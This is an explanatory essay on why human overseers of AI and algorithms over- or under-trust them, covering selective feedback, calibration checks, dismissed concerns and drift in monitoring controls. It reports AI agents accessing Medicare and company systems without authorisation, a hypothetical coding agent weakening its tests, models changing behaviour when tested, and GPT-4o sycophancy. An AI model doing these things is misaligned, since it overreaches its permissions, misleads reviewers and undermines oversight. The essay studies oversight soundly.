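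Workers did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases that the system wrongly placed in the highest-risk group, compared with 66% of all cases it placed there, so they rejected some of the false alarms. Below the top scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear pattern like this when the system overstated risk.

A worker could do all this without realising that a score was wrong, because if she weighs the call and the family's records for herself, she will disagree with mistaken scores more often than with correct ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that workers could still see the original records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They could not test either explanation because they were studying past decisions. Most of the errors in the scores were also small. Workers who joined later and never did the job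 without a score might not perform as well.

The workers do not seem to have noticed the fault in the system itself. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers might have noticed it if the tool had shown the data behind each score, although they might also have trusted the display and stopped checking the records. An overseer can evidently correct many individual outputs without noticing a fault in the system that produces them.

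### The case against relying on overseers

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that laws require too much of overseers. He examined 41 documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws, that call for people to oversee algorithms in the public sector. Some restrict decisions made by a machine alone, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

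He argues first that most research shows people cannot do what these policies require. For example, London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were, and American judges often detain people despite risk scores that favor release. He acknowledges the Allegheny County result as counterevidence. He also argues that a safeguard that does not work can do harm. It reassures the public, so agencies adopt systems they ought to repair or abandon. It also shifts blame for failures from the leaders who chose the system to front-line staff.

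Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use a score if it may inform only decisions that a judge would have reached anyway. If the score does change decisions, its errors matter, and he doubts that judges will catch them by using their discretion.

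The study of bail judges has since strengthened the first step, that people cannot oversee algorithms, as a claim about the average overseer. But some overseers in the study beat the algorithm, so the claim is too strong as a general one. The second step is harder to establish. Green shows that officials defend flawed systems by pointing to human oversight, but not how many agencies would have dropped those systems without that defense.

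His remedy does not depend on settling that question. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public review and approval. Asking for such evidence first is reasonable when overseers differ as much as the bail judges do.

### Approval fatigue, skill loss and fading evidence

None of these studies had people oversee an agent that takes hundreds of steps on its own. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing such agents makes people worse at oversight. Agents typically ask permission before certain actions, and users who approve one request after another stop paying close attention to them (approval fatigue). Users also face more plans, reasoning and tool calls than they have time to read.

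Skill loss takes longer to develop. Mitchell and colleagues draw on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises, and the less prepared she is when she has to take over. Newcomers may never acquire the skill. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. An agent that weakens the tests, as in the earlier example, would mislead a reviewer who makes that assumption.

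Approval fatigue probably raises a reviewer's criterion, and fewer or better-timed requests might lower it again. Skill loss lowers her sensitivity, which rest will not restore. Both lead to over-reliance. Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could spread if developers train agents on their users' approvals, because careless approvals would then reward the behaviour that the overseer failed to catch. Their argument relies on other people's research, including some developers' accounts of their own work, and they report no new experiment.

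Even an alert and skilled overseer needs reliable evidence of what the system is doing. In *Loss of Oversight*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues examine whether such evidence will remain available. They interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, academia and non-governmental organisations, and reviewed the literature. Their central finding is that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode without effective intervention.

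*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, UK AISI's summary of the report, says that existing oversight techniques largely work for today's systems but could degrade in more than twenty ways. One has already begun, as leading models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour. Another would follow if developers adopted designs in which a model reasons entirely in its internal state rather than in text that people can read. The experts disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant.

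The researchers based this forecast on expert judgement and did not test any overseers. If the forecast is right, an overseer's d′ will fall, through no fault of her own. UK AISI also warns that some of the loss could go unnoticed, because few people routinely track the properties that oversight depends on.

### Which conditions favour which error

The type of task is a rough guide to whether overseers will give an AI too much or too little weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most research on automation bias comes from cockpits, medical diagnosis and fault control, where a person could in principle find the right answer. Research on algorithm aversion comes mostly from forecasts of what people will do, where every forecaster is sometimes wrong. The radiologists are an exception, since they gave the AI too little weight when diagnosing.

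An overseer's confidence may be a better guide. In the quiz tournaments, teams that were confident in a wrong answer missed 16.9% of their chances to be helped, compared with 1.1% for teams that were unsure. Unsure teams were easier to mislead, giving up a right answer 8.8% of the time, compared with 1.3% for confident teams, although the 8.8% comes from only 34 cases. This evidence suggests that a company's most confident code reviewers would be more likely to reject sound code, and that reviewers working in an unfamiliar programming language would be more likely to approve faulty code.

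De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that having to answer to others for one's decisions reduces automation bias. But accountability can also increase reliance on a system if people can blame it for their mistakes. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation with cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright argues that the recommendation made a mistake less damaging for the judge, who could point to it if the defendant reoffended. An organisation that punishes people for overriding a system, but not for following it, should therefore expect over-reliance.

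Overseers were most often right to doubt the system when they had relevant information that it lacked or had misread. The hotline workers had the families' records, and the best judges had information about defendants that the algorithm lacked. Such information is not enough, though, because the weaker judges also had it and still made worse decisions than the algorithm.

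## Whether overseers can notice their own mistaken scepticism

Most of the bail judges who overrode the algorithm did worse than it would have, and they probably had no way of knowing. An overseer can discover that her doubt was mistaken by examining her own reasoning or by learning how the outputs she rejected would have turned out. But people are poor judges of their own bias, and in most jobs nobody tries out a rejected output.

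### Examining one's own reasoning

The bias blind spot is the tendency to see bias in other people more readily than in oneself. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, asked 24 Stanford students to rate from 1 to 9 how strongly they and the average American showed eight well-documented biases. The students gave themselves 5.31 on average and the average American 6.75. They may have had some reason to think themselves more analytical than most Americans, so the next year another 30 students compared themselves with their classmates. These students gave themselves 5.05 on average and their classmates 5.85, a smaller gap.

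Reading about a bias did little to help people see it in themselves. In a further experiment, 91 students rated themselves on six traits, such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better overall than the average Stanford student. They then read that 70–80% of people overrate themselves this way. Only 19 of the 79 (24%) accepted that their ratings were too flattering, while the other 60 called them accurate or too modest. About half of any group is above its median, so some of the 60 were surely right, but they made up about two-thirds of the 91 students, so some were probably wrong.

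Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, explains the blind spot partly by how people check themselves for bias. They look inward, although bias tends to work outside awareness. A reviewer who has just rejected a sound change from the coding agent will find reasons when she looks inward, perhaps an odd structure or an unfamiliar library. These reasons are real, but she can't observe whether she would have let the same oddities pass in a colleague's code.

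None of these participants was overseeing an AI system, and the biases concerned character and social judgement more than technical work. The results still suggest that if a provider gave overseers a written notice about automation bias, as it might under Article 14, many would think the notice was meant for someone else.

In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) tested whether people who overrate themselves also reject more of an AI's advice. Their 249 participants answered multiple-choice logic questions, saw an AI's answer to each and could then change their own. After six questions, they estimated how many they had got right. When the AI disagreed with them, participants who overestimated their score switched to its answer 32% of the time, compared with 53% for those who estimated correctly. The overestimators got 45% of their final answers right, but would have got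 67% right by always copying the AI.

He and colleagues connect this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who lack a skill also fail to see that they lack it. The comparison cannot establish the cause, because the same six answers determined both a participant's score and whether she was classed as overconfident. Rejecting good advice lowers a person's score, and a low score makes an ordinary self-estimate look inflated, so some participants may have counted as overconfident because they had rejected good advice. The overconfident participants were also no better at resisting bad advice. When they had started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 27% of the time, compared with 41% for participants who estimated their scores accurately, though the difference was not statistically reliable.

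An overseer's confidence is also an unreliable guide to whether she is right. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, describes experiments by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in which people were 65–70% confident when they were right about half the time. In one experiment, participants judged whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. The book also reports a 1965 study by Oskamp in which the gap between subjects' confidence and their accuracy grew as they read more of a case history. So when a reviewer feels surer of a fault after an hour with the code, her confidence may have grown more than the evidence justifies.

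Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suggest that people give more weight to considerations that fit the answer they have chosen than to those that contradict it. This might happen while they search their memory or afterwards, when they review the evidence and decide how confident to be. In the second case, an overseer could reject an output for a good reason and then become far too sure of the rejection.

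### Why rejected outputs leave no evidence

Overseers would learn to correct these errors if they saw the results of all their decisions, but they usually see only some. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 changes, Reviewer B accepts 875, of which 20 are faulty, and wrongly rejects 95 sound ones. Suppose customers report crashes and engineers trace them to all 20 faulty changes. The 95 sound changes never run, so nobody learns that they would have worked.

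She has made 115 errors but learns of only 20, all of which came from trusting too much, so she would naturally conclude that she should reject more. The table shows what happens if she lowers her criterion twice while her sensitivity stays the same (d′ 1.535).

| Criterion (c) | Faults that surface | Mistaken rejections that nobody sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 20 | 95 |
| 0 | 11 | 210 |
| −0.5 | 5 | 375 |

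Each step looks like progress to the overseer and her manager because the number of known errors falls, but she can't see from her own experience what is lost as a result.

However, 855 of the 875 changes she first accepted work, and these successes may encourage the learned carelessness described earlier. Whether the successes or the 20 failures affect her more probably depends on how painful the failures are. But she cannot learn from any accepted change, whether it works or not, that she was wrong to reject a different one.

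Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju and colleagues illustrate it with bail decisions, where a court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases him. The judge's own decisions determine which cases are observed, so those cases are not a random sample. This makes it harder for researchers to compare a judge with an algorithm, and for a judge to learn from her record.

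The psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth asked in 1978 why people stay confident in judgement that research shows to be poor. They opened with La Rochefoucauld's remark that everyone complains of his memory and no one of his judgement. Their explanation draws on people's difficulty in seeking evidence against their own judgement and on the effects of positive and negative feedback.

What happens after a reviewer accepts a change can mislead her. Reviewer C rejects changes more or less at random, but because faults are rare, 831 of the 875 changes she accepts (95%) are sound, compared with 98% for Reviewer B. If Reviewer C judges herself by these results, she has little reason to suspect that her rejections are worthless.

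*Living and Learning*, a paper on recruiters who never see how rejected applicants would have performed, suggests that people do not allow for the missing cases, though in principle they could. It describes beliefs as sensitive to the cases a person has seen, and argues that the mind cannot adjust for how those cases were selected, even when that person selected them.

An overseer's own actions can also produce false confirmation. Hogarth (2015) retells the story of an early 20th-century New York physician who was famous for diagnosing typhoid early. He felt each patient's tongue before making his prediction, and the prediction always came true because his hands carried the disease from one patient to the next. Hogarth calls settings with poor, misleading or missing feedback "wicked" learning environments. A code reviewer could create a similar setting. If the agent rewrites every change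 she rejects and the new version works, she may take this as proof that the original was broken, even if it would have worked too.

How easily overseers notice that they have wrongly rejected an AI's finding depends on what happens next. If a radiologist rejects an AI's finding that a scan is clear, she will order more tests, which may soon prove the AI right. But if she rejects its finding of disease, the scan may not be checked again until the patient becomes ill. Similarly, nobody investigates a dismissed concern, so if it was true, the fault remains in the system and may surface months later, when few people remember who raised the concern.

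De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard statistical adjustments for biased samples often fail on records of past decisions, even when the records contain everything the decision-makers knew. For example, if the company's reviewers reject every change that affects the payment system, an analyst has no accepted changes of that kind from which to estimate how the rejected ones would have performed.

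### When people go looking for evidence

An overseer who gets no feedback could try to compensate by researching each output more thoroughly. Recchia and colleagues tested this in two experiments with questions too hard for most participants to answer unaided.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe the preliminary study in *Confirmation bias*. They recruited 192 people online and asked each four questions with two possible answers, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, discussed the question with GPT-3.5 and then revised their estimates. When asked directly, GPT-3.5 answered three of each participant's four questions correctly.

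Before getting help, participants chose the right answer 55% of the time. When they said they were doing more than guessing, they were right 60% of the time, so their confidence was only slightly informative. After talking to the model they reached 69%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying its direct answers. A group that first read the model's arguments for both answers reached 73%, not significantly different from the model alone.

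Overseers could try to guard against their own bias by reading both arguments. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, this made people move less towards the model's answer, and an exploratory analysis found that they were right more often when the model was wrong. But the study found no reliable sign that the arguments helped people to follow the model more selectively, trusting it when it was right and resisting it when it was wrong. In the terms of signal detection theory, this looks more like a change of criterion than a gain in sensitivity. People who read the arguments also gave less accurate probability estimates. Their average Brier score, which measures the squared gap between stated probabilities and what turns out to be true, was 0.376, compared with 0.329 for those who saw no arguments (lower is better).

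Participants still gave the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions where the model's direct answer had been wrong, mostly when the conversation contained a concrete sign of a problem. In 20 of these conversations, the model switched to supporting the right answer. In 40, participants got it to contradict itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways.

The main experiment, reported in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the version published at the AAAI conference, allowed much more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the UK to work through 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered the same subjects as before (two areas of law, surgery and Lojban) and again had two possible answers. For each question, participants estimated how likely each answer was, then revised their estimate after seeing an answer and argument from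 GPT-4, which they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using generative AI, and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Half the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

Participants with the list got 73% right and those without it got 74%, a difference well within chance. Neither group did better than the model, despite roughly 16 hours of research per person. In both groups, research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose more when it was right.

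Misleading evidence can make anyone more confident in a wrong answer, but over many wrong answers, someone who weighed the evidence correctly would on average lose confidence as she learned more. The participants' confidence in wrong answers rose on average, so something went wrong in their research or in how they interpreted it. One participant wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", and concluded that the AI must be right. That conclusion is reasonable only if the search would probably have found a contradiction if there was one. Experts judged that only 39% of the research questions GPT-4 suggested were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

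Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias. Lack of expertise could also explain part of it, because a layperson may read the sentence that refutes a legal argument without realising that it does. Everyone in the study saw the model's answer before doing research, so there was no comparison group that used the same sources without seeing it. Recchia and colleagues say the effect might be weaker with expert judges or better oversight methods. The experiment also used a model from 2023. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but its arguments for them might be more convincing.

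This is evidence of a bias towards trust. That research also entrenches mistaken doubt is an inference. A reviewer with the same habit who thinks the agent is careless would look for signs of carelessness, find nothing that proves the change safe, and reject it with more confidence than before. Some support comes from the quiz teams that kept a wrong answer when one of two agents agreed with them. But Recchia and colleagues told their participants that the model was usually right, and people who distrust a system for their own reasons may search differently. To test this directly, researchers could tell some overseers that a system is often wrong, give them sound outputs to research, and measure whether their doubt grows.

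### The case for calibration

The pessimistic view can go too far, because people can learn to be well calibrated, meaning that things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Weather forecasters are the usual example. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained. After a few hundred forecasts, she can detect her bias without relying on introspection by checking whether it rained on about 70% of the days she gave that chance.

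The research on the blind spot partly supports this view. The students who thought themselves less biased than their classmates didn't think themselves less prone to procrastination, fear of public speaking or the planning fallacy (expecting to finish work sooner than one does). Pronin and colleagues argue that people acknowledge these failings because the results become obvious, though they couldn't fully rule out that such failings are just less embarrassing to admit. They also remark, from their own missed deadlines, that admitting the planning fallacy afterwards doesn't seem to stop people from repeating it.

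People can also know something about the limits of their knowledge. An earlier study by Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model answered difficult questions better than the people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the study's conversations and found that people did best on factual questions when they exchanged few messages with the model. They suggest that participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. People can use this strategy without being able to catch the model's errors, as long as they know roughly when their own knowledge is good enough. Another possible explanation for the pattern is that harder questions led to longer conversations. As models improve, there will also be fewer questions that an overseer can answer better than the model.

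Feedback improved self-assessment in the experiment by He and colleagues too. Some participants worked through four practice questions, with feedback that gave the right answers and explained their mistakes. Among those who had misjudged their scores, the average error fell from 1.67 questions out of six to 1.14. Some of that improvement would have happened anyway, because people chosen for a large error in one round tend to make a smaller one in the next.

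Overseers can probably become well calibrated if someone scores their judgements promptly and they judge similar cases repeatedly. In ordinary oversight, they seldom get prompt scoring for the outputs they reject. Calibration in one subject may also not transfer to another. Koriat and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people became better at stating probabilities, but the improvement did not carry over to questions with different content. A reviewer who is well calibrated about database code may not be well calibrated about security code.

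### A check on one's own rejections

An organisation can create the missing feedback by testing some of what its overseers reject. For the check to measure calibration, the overseer has to record her confidence when she decides. Reviewer B would write down how likely she thinks each change is to be faulty. If she waited until she heard the result, she could easily persuade herself that she had never been very sure.

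The company then draws a random sample of her rejections. If she picked the sample herself, she might choose the cases she already doubts, and a sample of disputed cases would make her look worse than she is. An engineer who doesn't know what she decided runs the sampled changes in an isolated copy of the software and examines them. Mixing in some changes she accepted helps conceal her decisions and may reveal faults that have not surfaced yet.

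Suppose the company tests 50 of her 125 rejections and gets these results (the figures are invented, like the rest of the example).

| Her stated chance of a fault | Rejections tested | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22 | 3 (14%) |
| 80% | 18 | 4 (22%) |
| 95% | 10 | 5 (50%) |

The overseer gave these changes an average 74% chance of being faulty, but only 24% were. With 50 cases, the true share could lie between about 14% and 37%, still far below what she expected. Her Brier score is 0.42, worse than the 0.18 she would have scored by saying 24% every time. She can still tell which changes are more likely to be faulty, since the ones she was surest about were faulty most often.

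The result does not prove that she should reject fewer changes. Rejecting a change with a 24% chance of a fault makes sense if a missed fault is more than about three times as bad as losing a sound repair (76 divided by 24). If she had rated these changes at 24%, her rejections could have been deliberate caution. But she believes she is mostly stopping faulty code, and neither she nor her manager can weigh the loss of sound repairs that they don't know about. If the company decides that a missed fault is only twice as bad, she should start accepting some of the changes she now rejects, beginning with those she rated at 60%.

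She should see the result for each change soon, while she still remembers why she rejected it. Once there are enough results, the company should also separate them by type of change, because she may be well calibrated on one type and poorly calibrated on another.

The method works for code because engineers can run a rejected change without harming anyone. A hospital can do something similar by asking a second radiologist to read scans on which the first overruled the AI, though this only compares two opinions unless later tests settle the diagnosis. An employer cannot easily find out how a rejected applicant would have performed, and a court cannot release defendants it considers dangerous to check its judges' decisions. Employers and courts can still test overseers by seeding their work with past cases that have known outcomes. Courts that assign cases more or less at random can also compare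 strict judges with lenient ones, as the researchers did in the bail study.

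## Why concerns are dismissed before they are examined, and what that costs

A company can test the changes its reviewers reject, but it can find out whether a dismissed concern was true only by having someone examine it, which is the work the dismissal avoided.

### When examining a concern pays

Take the code reviewer's concern that the coding agent is weakening its tests. In this invented example, an engineer needs 10 hours to examine a concern. If the concern is true, she has an 80% chance of confirming it, and confirming it early saves the company 2,000 hours of later repairs. Examining a true concern therefore saves 0.8 × 2,000 = 1,600 hours on average. If p is the chance that the concern is true, examining it pays when

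p × 1,600 > 10

which means when p is above 0.625%, or one in 160. A manager who is 99% sure that a concern is false should still have an engineer examine it. The threshold moves with the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Assumptions | Examining pays if more than this share of concerns is true |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.625% (1 in 160) |
| Examining takes 40 hours | 2.5% (1 in 40) |
| Examining confirms only 20% of true concerns | 2.5% (1 in 40) |
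| Confirming a problem saves only 200 hours | 6.25% (1 in 16) |
| All three changes together | Never |

This threshold is for deciding whether to investigate a concern, and it is far lower than what anyone should require before believing the concern or switching off the agent. A manager may be right to doubt a concern and still make an expensive mistake by not investigating it. On the original figures, dismissing concerns without examining them makes sense only if more than 159 in 160 are false, and research on confidence gives little reason to trust anyone's sense of certainty to that degree.

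### A higher standard for unwelcome news

A concern is usually bad news for the person who has to deal with it. If it is true, a launch may be delayed, or a system she approved may be faulty. Motivated scepticism is the tendency to demand more evidence for an unwelcome conclusion than for a welcome one. The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied it in 1992 by telling people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited, according to Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. Such research suggests that people stop looking for evidence once what they have favours the conclusion they want.

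A manager who gives a concern extra scrutiny is not always biased. If an agent has passed 50 careful audits, one engineer's report is weaker evidence against it than the same report would be against a new agent. A fairer test of bias is whether the manager is equally strict with good news. If she wants to see the fault reproduced three times before she acts, but accepts one clean test run as proof that nothing is wrong, she is holding bad news to a stricter standard.

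The higher standard of proof does more damage in an organisation than in a saliva test. Someone who distrusts her own test result can wait longer or look for more evidence herself, but a manager who distrusts a reviewer's concern can ask the reviewer to supply the evidence. The reviewer may not have the access or time to do so, in which case the concern is dropped before anyone has examined it.

### Fatigue from false alarms

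People who repeatedly check alarms that turn out to be false come to expect the next one to be false. They are often right, but they are wrong to conclude that an alarm is not worth checking just because it is probably false.

In another invented example, an automatic monitor checks 10,000 sessions of the coding agent, 10 of which contain a real problem. It flags 9 of those 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the others, about 500 sessions, so fewer than 2% of its alerts are true. An analyst who spends 500 hours examining 50 randomly chosen alerts has about a 40% chance of finding only false ones. If that happens, she could easily conclude that the monitor is useless. But the share of true alerts is almost three times the one-in-160 threshold, so on the earlier figures she should keep going.

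Fatigue from false reports can also lead people to overlook reports from reliable sources. In September 2026 OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance, Medicare, to report that one of its AI agents had broken into a Medicare statistics portal. The email went to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that a minister later said staff checked the inbox once a day and that it was prone to hoaxes. The daily check may have had more to do with staffing than fatigue, but it still meant that a true report from the company responsible was left waiting along with the hoaxes.

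### The penalty for finding nothing

When few concerns are true, most examinations find nothing. If 1% of concerns are true and an engineer confirms 80% of those, she will examine 125 concerns on average for each problem she finds. How her manager judges the other 124 examinations will affect whether she keeps examining concerns.

Financial auditors face a similar problem. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016) tested how audit seniors, who supervise junior staff, rate a subordinate's doubts. Some of the same researchers repeated the experiment in a 2019 paper of the same title, by Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues, and reported results from both experiments. The seniors read about Sam, a fictional junior auditor who notices that a division's revenue has grown by 7% although its workforce and floor space have each shrunk by about a fifth. Sam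 investigates and goes well over budget. Some seniors read that the division had recorded revenue too early, while the others read that it had moved some work overseas and its accounts were correct.

Sam did the same work for the same reasons whether or not it uncovered an error. When Sam had kept the supervisor informed, the 2016 seniors gave Sam an average of 3.18 for finding an error and 1.69 for finding none, on a scale from −5 (below expectations) to +5 (above expectations). In 2019, another 89 seniors gave 3.26 and 1.65. Explaining the extra work in the budget file made no significant difference to the ratings. IFAC, the international accountants' federation, reports that the gap remained even when the seniors had approved the extra work.

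Brazel and colleagues call the lower rating a penalty, but Marshall, Mullis and colleagues disagree. In their two experiments with practising auditors, they separated the effects of investigating, finding an error and exceeding the budget. They concluded that supervisors reward auditors who find an error but do not penalise those who find none. The earlier experiments' ratings fit this conclusion, since 1.65 is still above the midpoint, which meant "met expectations".

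An auditor deciding whether to investigate an inconsistency also needs to know how she would be rated for ignoring it, which Brazel and colleagues did not test. If her supervisor never hears of the inconsistency, ignoring it probably does her no harm and keeps her within budget. A system that rewards only discoveries can therefore discourage examination without punishing anyone, because auditors are seldom rewarded when 124 examinations find nothing for each one that finds something.

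An obvious remedy is to reward well-founded doubts whether or not they reveal a problem, but this can make people less sceptical later. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* (Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, 2021) reports three experiments with auditors. Those who had been rewarded for a justified doubt that revealed no problem were less sceptical on later tasks with warning signs, and less willing to tell their managers about severe ones. The proposed explanation is that the reward was better than they had expected, so they avoided risks to protect what they had gained. All of these experiments concern the auditing of accounts, so it is unclear how far they apply to people who examine concerns about AI.

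### Getting used to warning signs

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the phrase "normalisation of deviance" to describe a process she traced in the years before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986. Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets after earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any. The shuttle returned safely each time, and people at NASA and its contractor came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. When some of the contractor's engineers objected to launching in cold weather, the record of successful flights weakened their case.

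This differs from fatigue because the warnings pointed to a real fault in the seals, and people changed their idea of what counted as a problem. A run of safe flights is weak evidence for that change. If a fault destroyed one flight in 25, to take an invented figure, ten flights in a row would still end safely about two-thirds of the time.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, describe how something similar could happen at a company whose AI agents write its own code. They applied three methods from safety engineering to a generic AI developer. Their analysis shows how controls that all work as designed could weaken together over weeks and months:

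- staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem;
- exceptions to the agent's permissions accumulate;
- review requirements stay the same while the agent submits more and more changes;
- nobody updates the agent's standing instructions after the company upgrades the model.

Each decision can be sensible by itself, but they all reduce control and respond to the same pressures, which Carlucci and colleagues identify as productivity, alert fatigue and trust. The reviewers' standard also shifts as the agent writes more of the code, tests and documentation. They increasingly compare its new changes with its old ones, so any consistent error comes to look normal.

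A monitoring rule that has never caught anything may be useless, or the fault it detects may be rare. If the fault occurs in one change out of 5,000, there is an 82% chance that it will not occur in the first 1,000 changes. Reviewers cannot tell from the rule's record whether it works, but they could test it by deliberately introducing the fault. If a company removes the rule, the record will still show no faults after one occurs.

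Carlucci and colleagues found no role named in AI developers' published safety frameworks as responsible for keeping the policies behind such controls up to date. They found a role that can temporarily extend an AI system's deployment before an audit, but none with the matching power to reduce it. Their analysis rests entirely on public documents about how the work is supposed to happen, so such roles may exist inside the companies. They also say they have not confirmed that the drift occurs in practice.

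### How dismissal feeds itself

A manager's estimate of how often concerns are true can improve only if someone examines them. Suppose 4 of the 200 concerns a company receives each year are true, but the manager believes that only one in 500 is. Given that belief and the earlier figures, she is right to dismiss them all. At the end of the year, her records show 200 concerns and no confirmed problems. If she takes this as evidence, she will lower her estimate further, even though nobody checked whether any of the concerns were true.

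If the company had examined all 200 reports, it would have spent 2,000 hours, confirmed about three problems and saved about 6,400 hours. The manager may correct the estimate after later incidents, but only if someone connects them with the old reports. Meanwhile, people who expect to be dismissed may stop reporting, and the manager may wrongly take the lack of reports as a sign of safety.

Experience can justify a policy of dismissing concerns, but it takes a lot. To be 95% confident that fewer than one concern in 160 is true, a company would have to examine about 600 in a row without confirming any, given that each examination has a 20% chance of missing a real problem. At 200 concerns a year, that would take three years. A manager who dismisses concerns because earlier ones never turned out to be anything should be able to say how many the company examined.

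### The testers' unease about GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

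Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The tests that OpenAI used to decide on a launch generally had good results, but none of them measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update also seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update and later said this was the wrong decision.

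OpenAI weighed the testers' vague concern against its measurements, but these did not cover what the testers had noticed, so they could not show whether the testers were right. Some of the measurements may have been misleading. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks may have made the model more agreeable, and its trials with users relied partly on the same ratings. A model that had learned to please people would do well in such a trial. Asking the testers what exactly felt off, and then testing for it, would have been a better check than a larger trial.

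The auditors' ratings are a reason not to judge this decision only by how it turned out. OpenAI does not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that proved harmless. If they often did, launching despite their unease may have been less careless than it looks now. Even so, OpenAI could have found out what was bothering them with little effort.

### Faults that nobody noticed

By contrast, some incidents in 2026 came with no warning to dismiss. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to the test instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected. Anthropic said that neither it nor Irregular, its partner running the test environment, had known about this, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude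 breached three companies during security tests* (2026).

The earliest incident dated from April. Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports that Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic halted its tests on 23 July, identified the incidents the next day and told the three organisations on 27 July, according to Financial Express' *How Anthropic's Claude AI 'gained unauthorised access' to 3 organisations*. Once Anthropic looked, it took about a day to find a fault that had gone unnoticed for about three months.

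The test records had contained evidence. Mondaq describes a run in which a model concluded that its target was a real system and stopped. Nobody had read that record and no monitor had flagged it, so it never became a concern. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) found something similar on a smaller scale, in a single case with one operator and one platform. The operator could catch faults in behaviour they could inspect, but the clearest failures were in backups, audits, monitoring and automatic recovery, where the only evidence came from the software itself.

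The Medicare breach involved several kinds of failure. An internal OpenAI agent, which had been asked to research medical spending, got into the statistics portal in June 2026 and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The table is based on the timeline in Information Age.

| Period in 2026 | Length | State of knowledge |
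|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | Nobody has noticed the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI's security team has recorded it but not told the agency |
| 10 to 11 September | Almost 36 hours | OpenAI's email is in the agency's inbox, unnoticed |
| 11 to 15 September | 4 days | The agency's staff assess the report and confirm the vulnerability |

For most of that time there was no concern to dismiss. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the breach in a review of its agents' past runs, and that Australia's prime minister said an investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect it.

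OpenAI also did not dismiss the problem during the next 29 days. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI has since said that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Even when a concern is examined, the people at risk are not protected until someone tells them about it.

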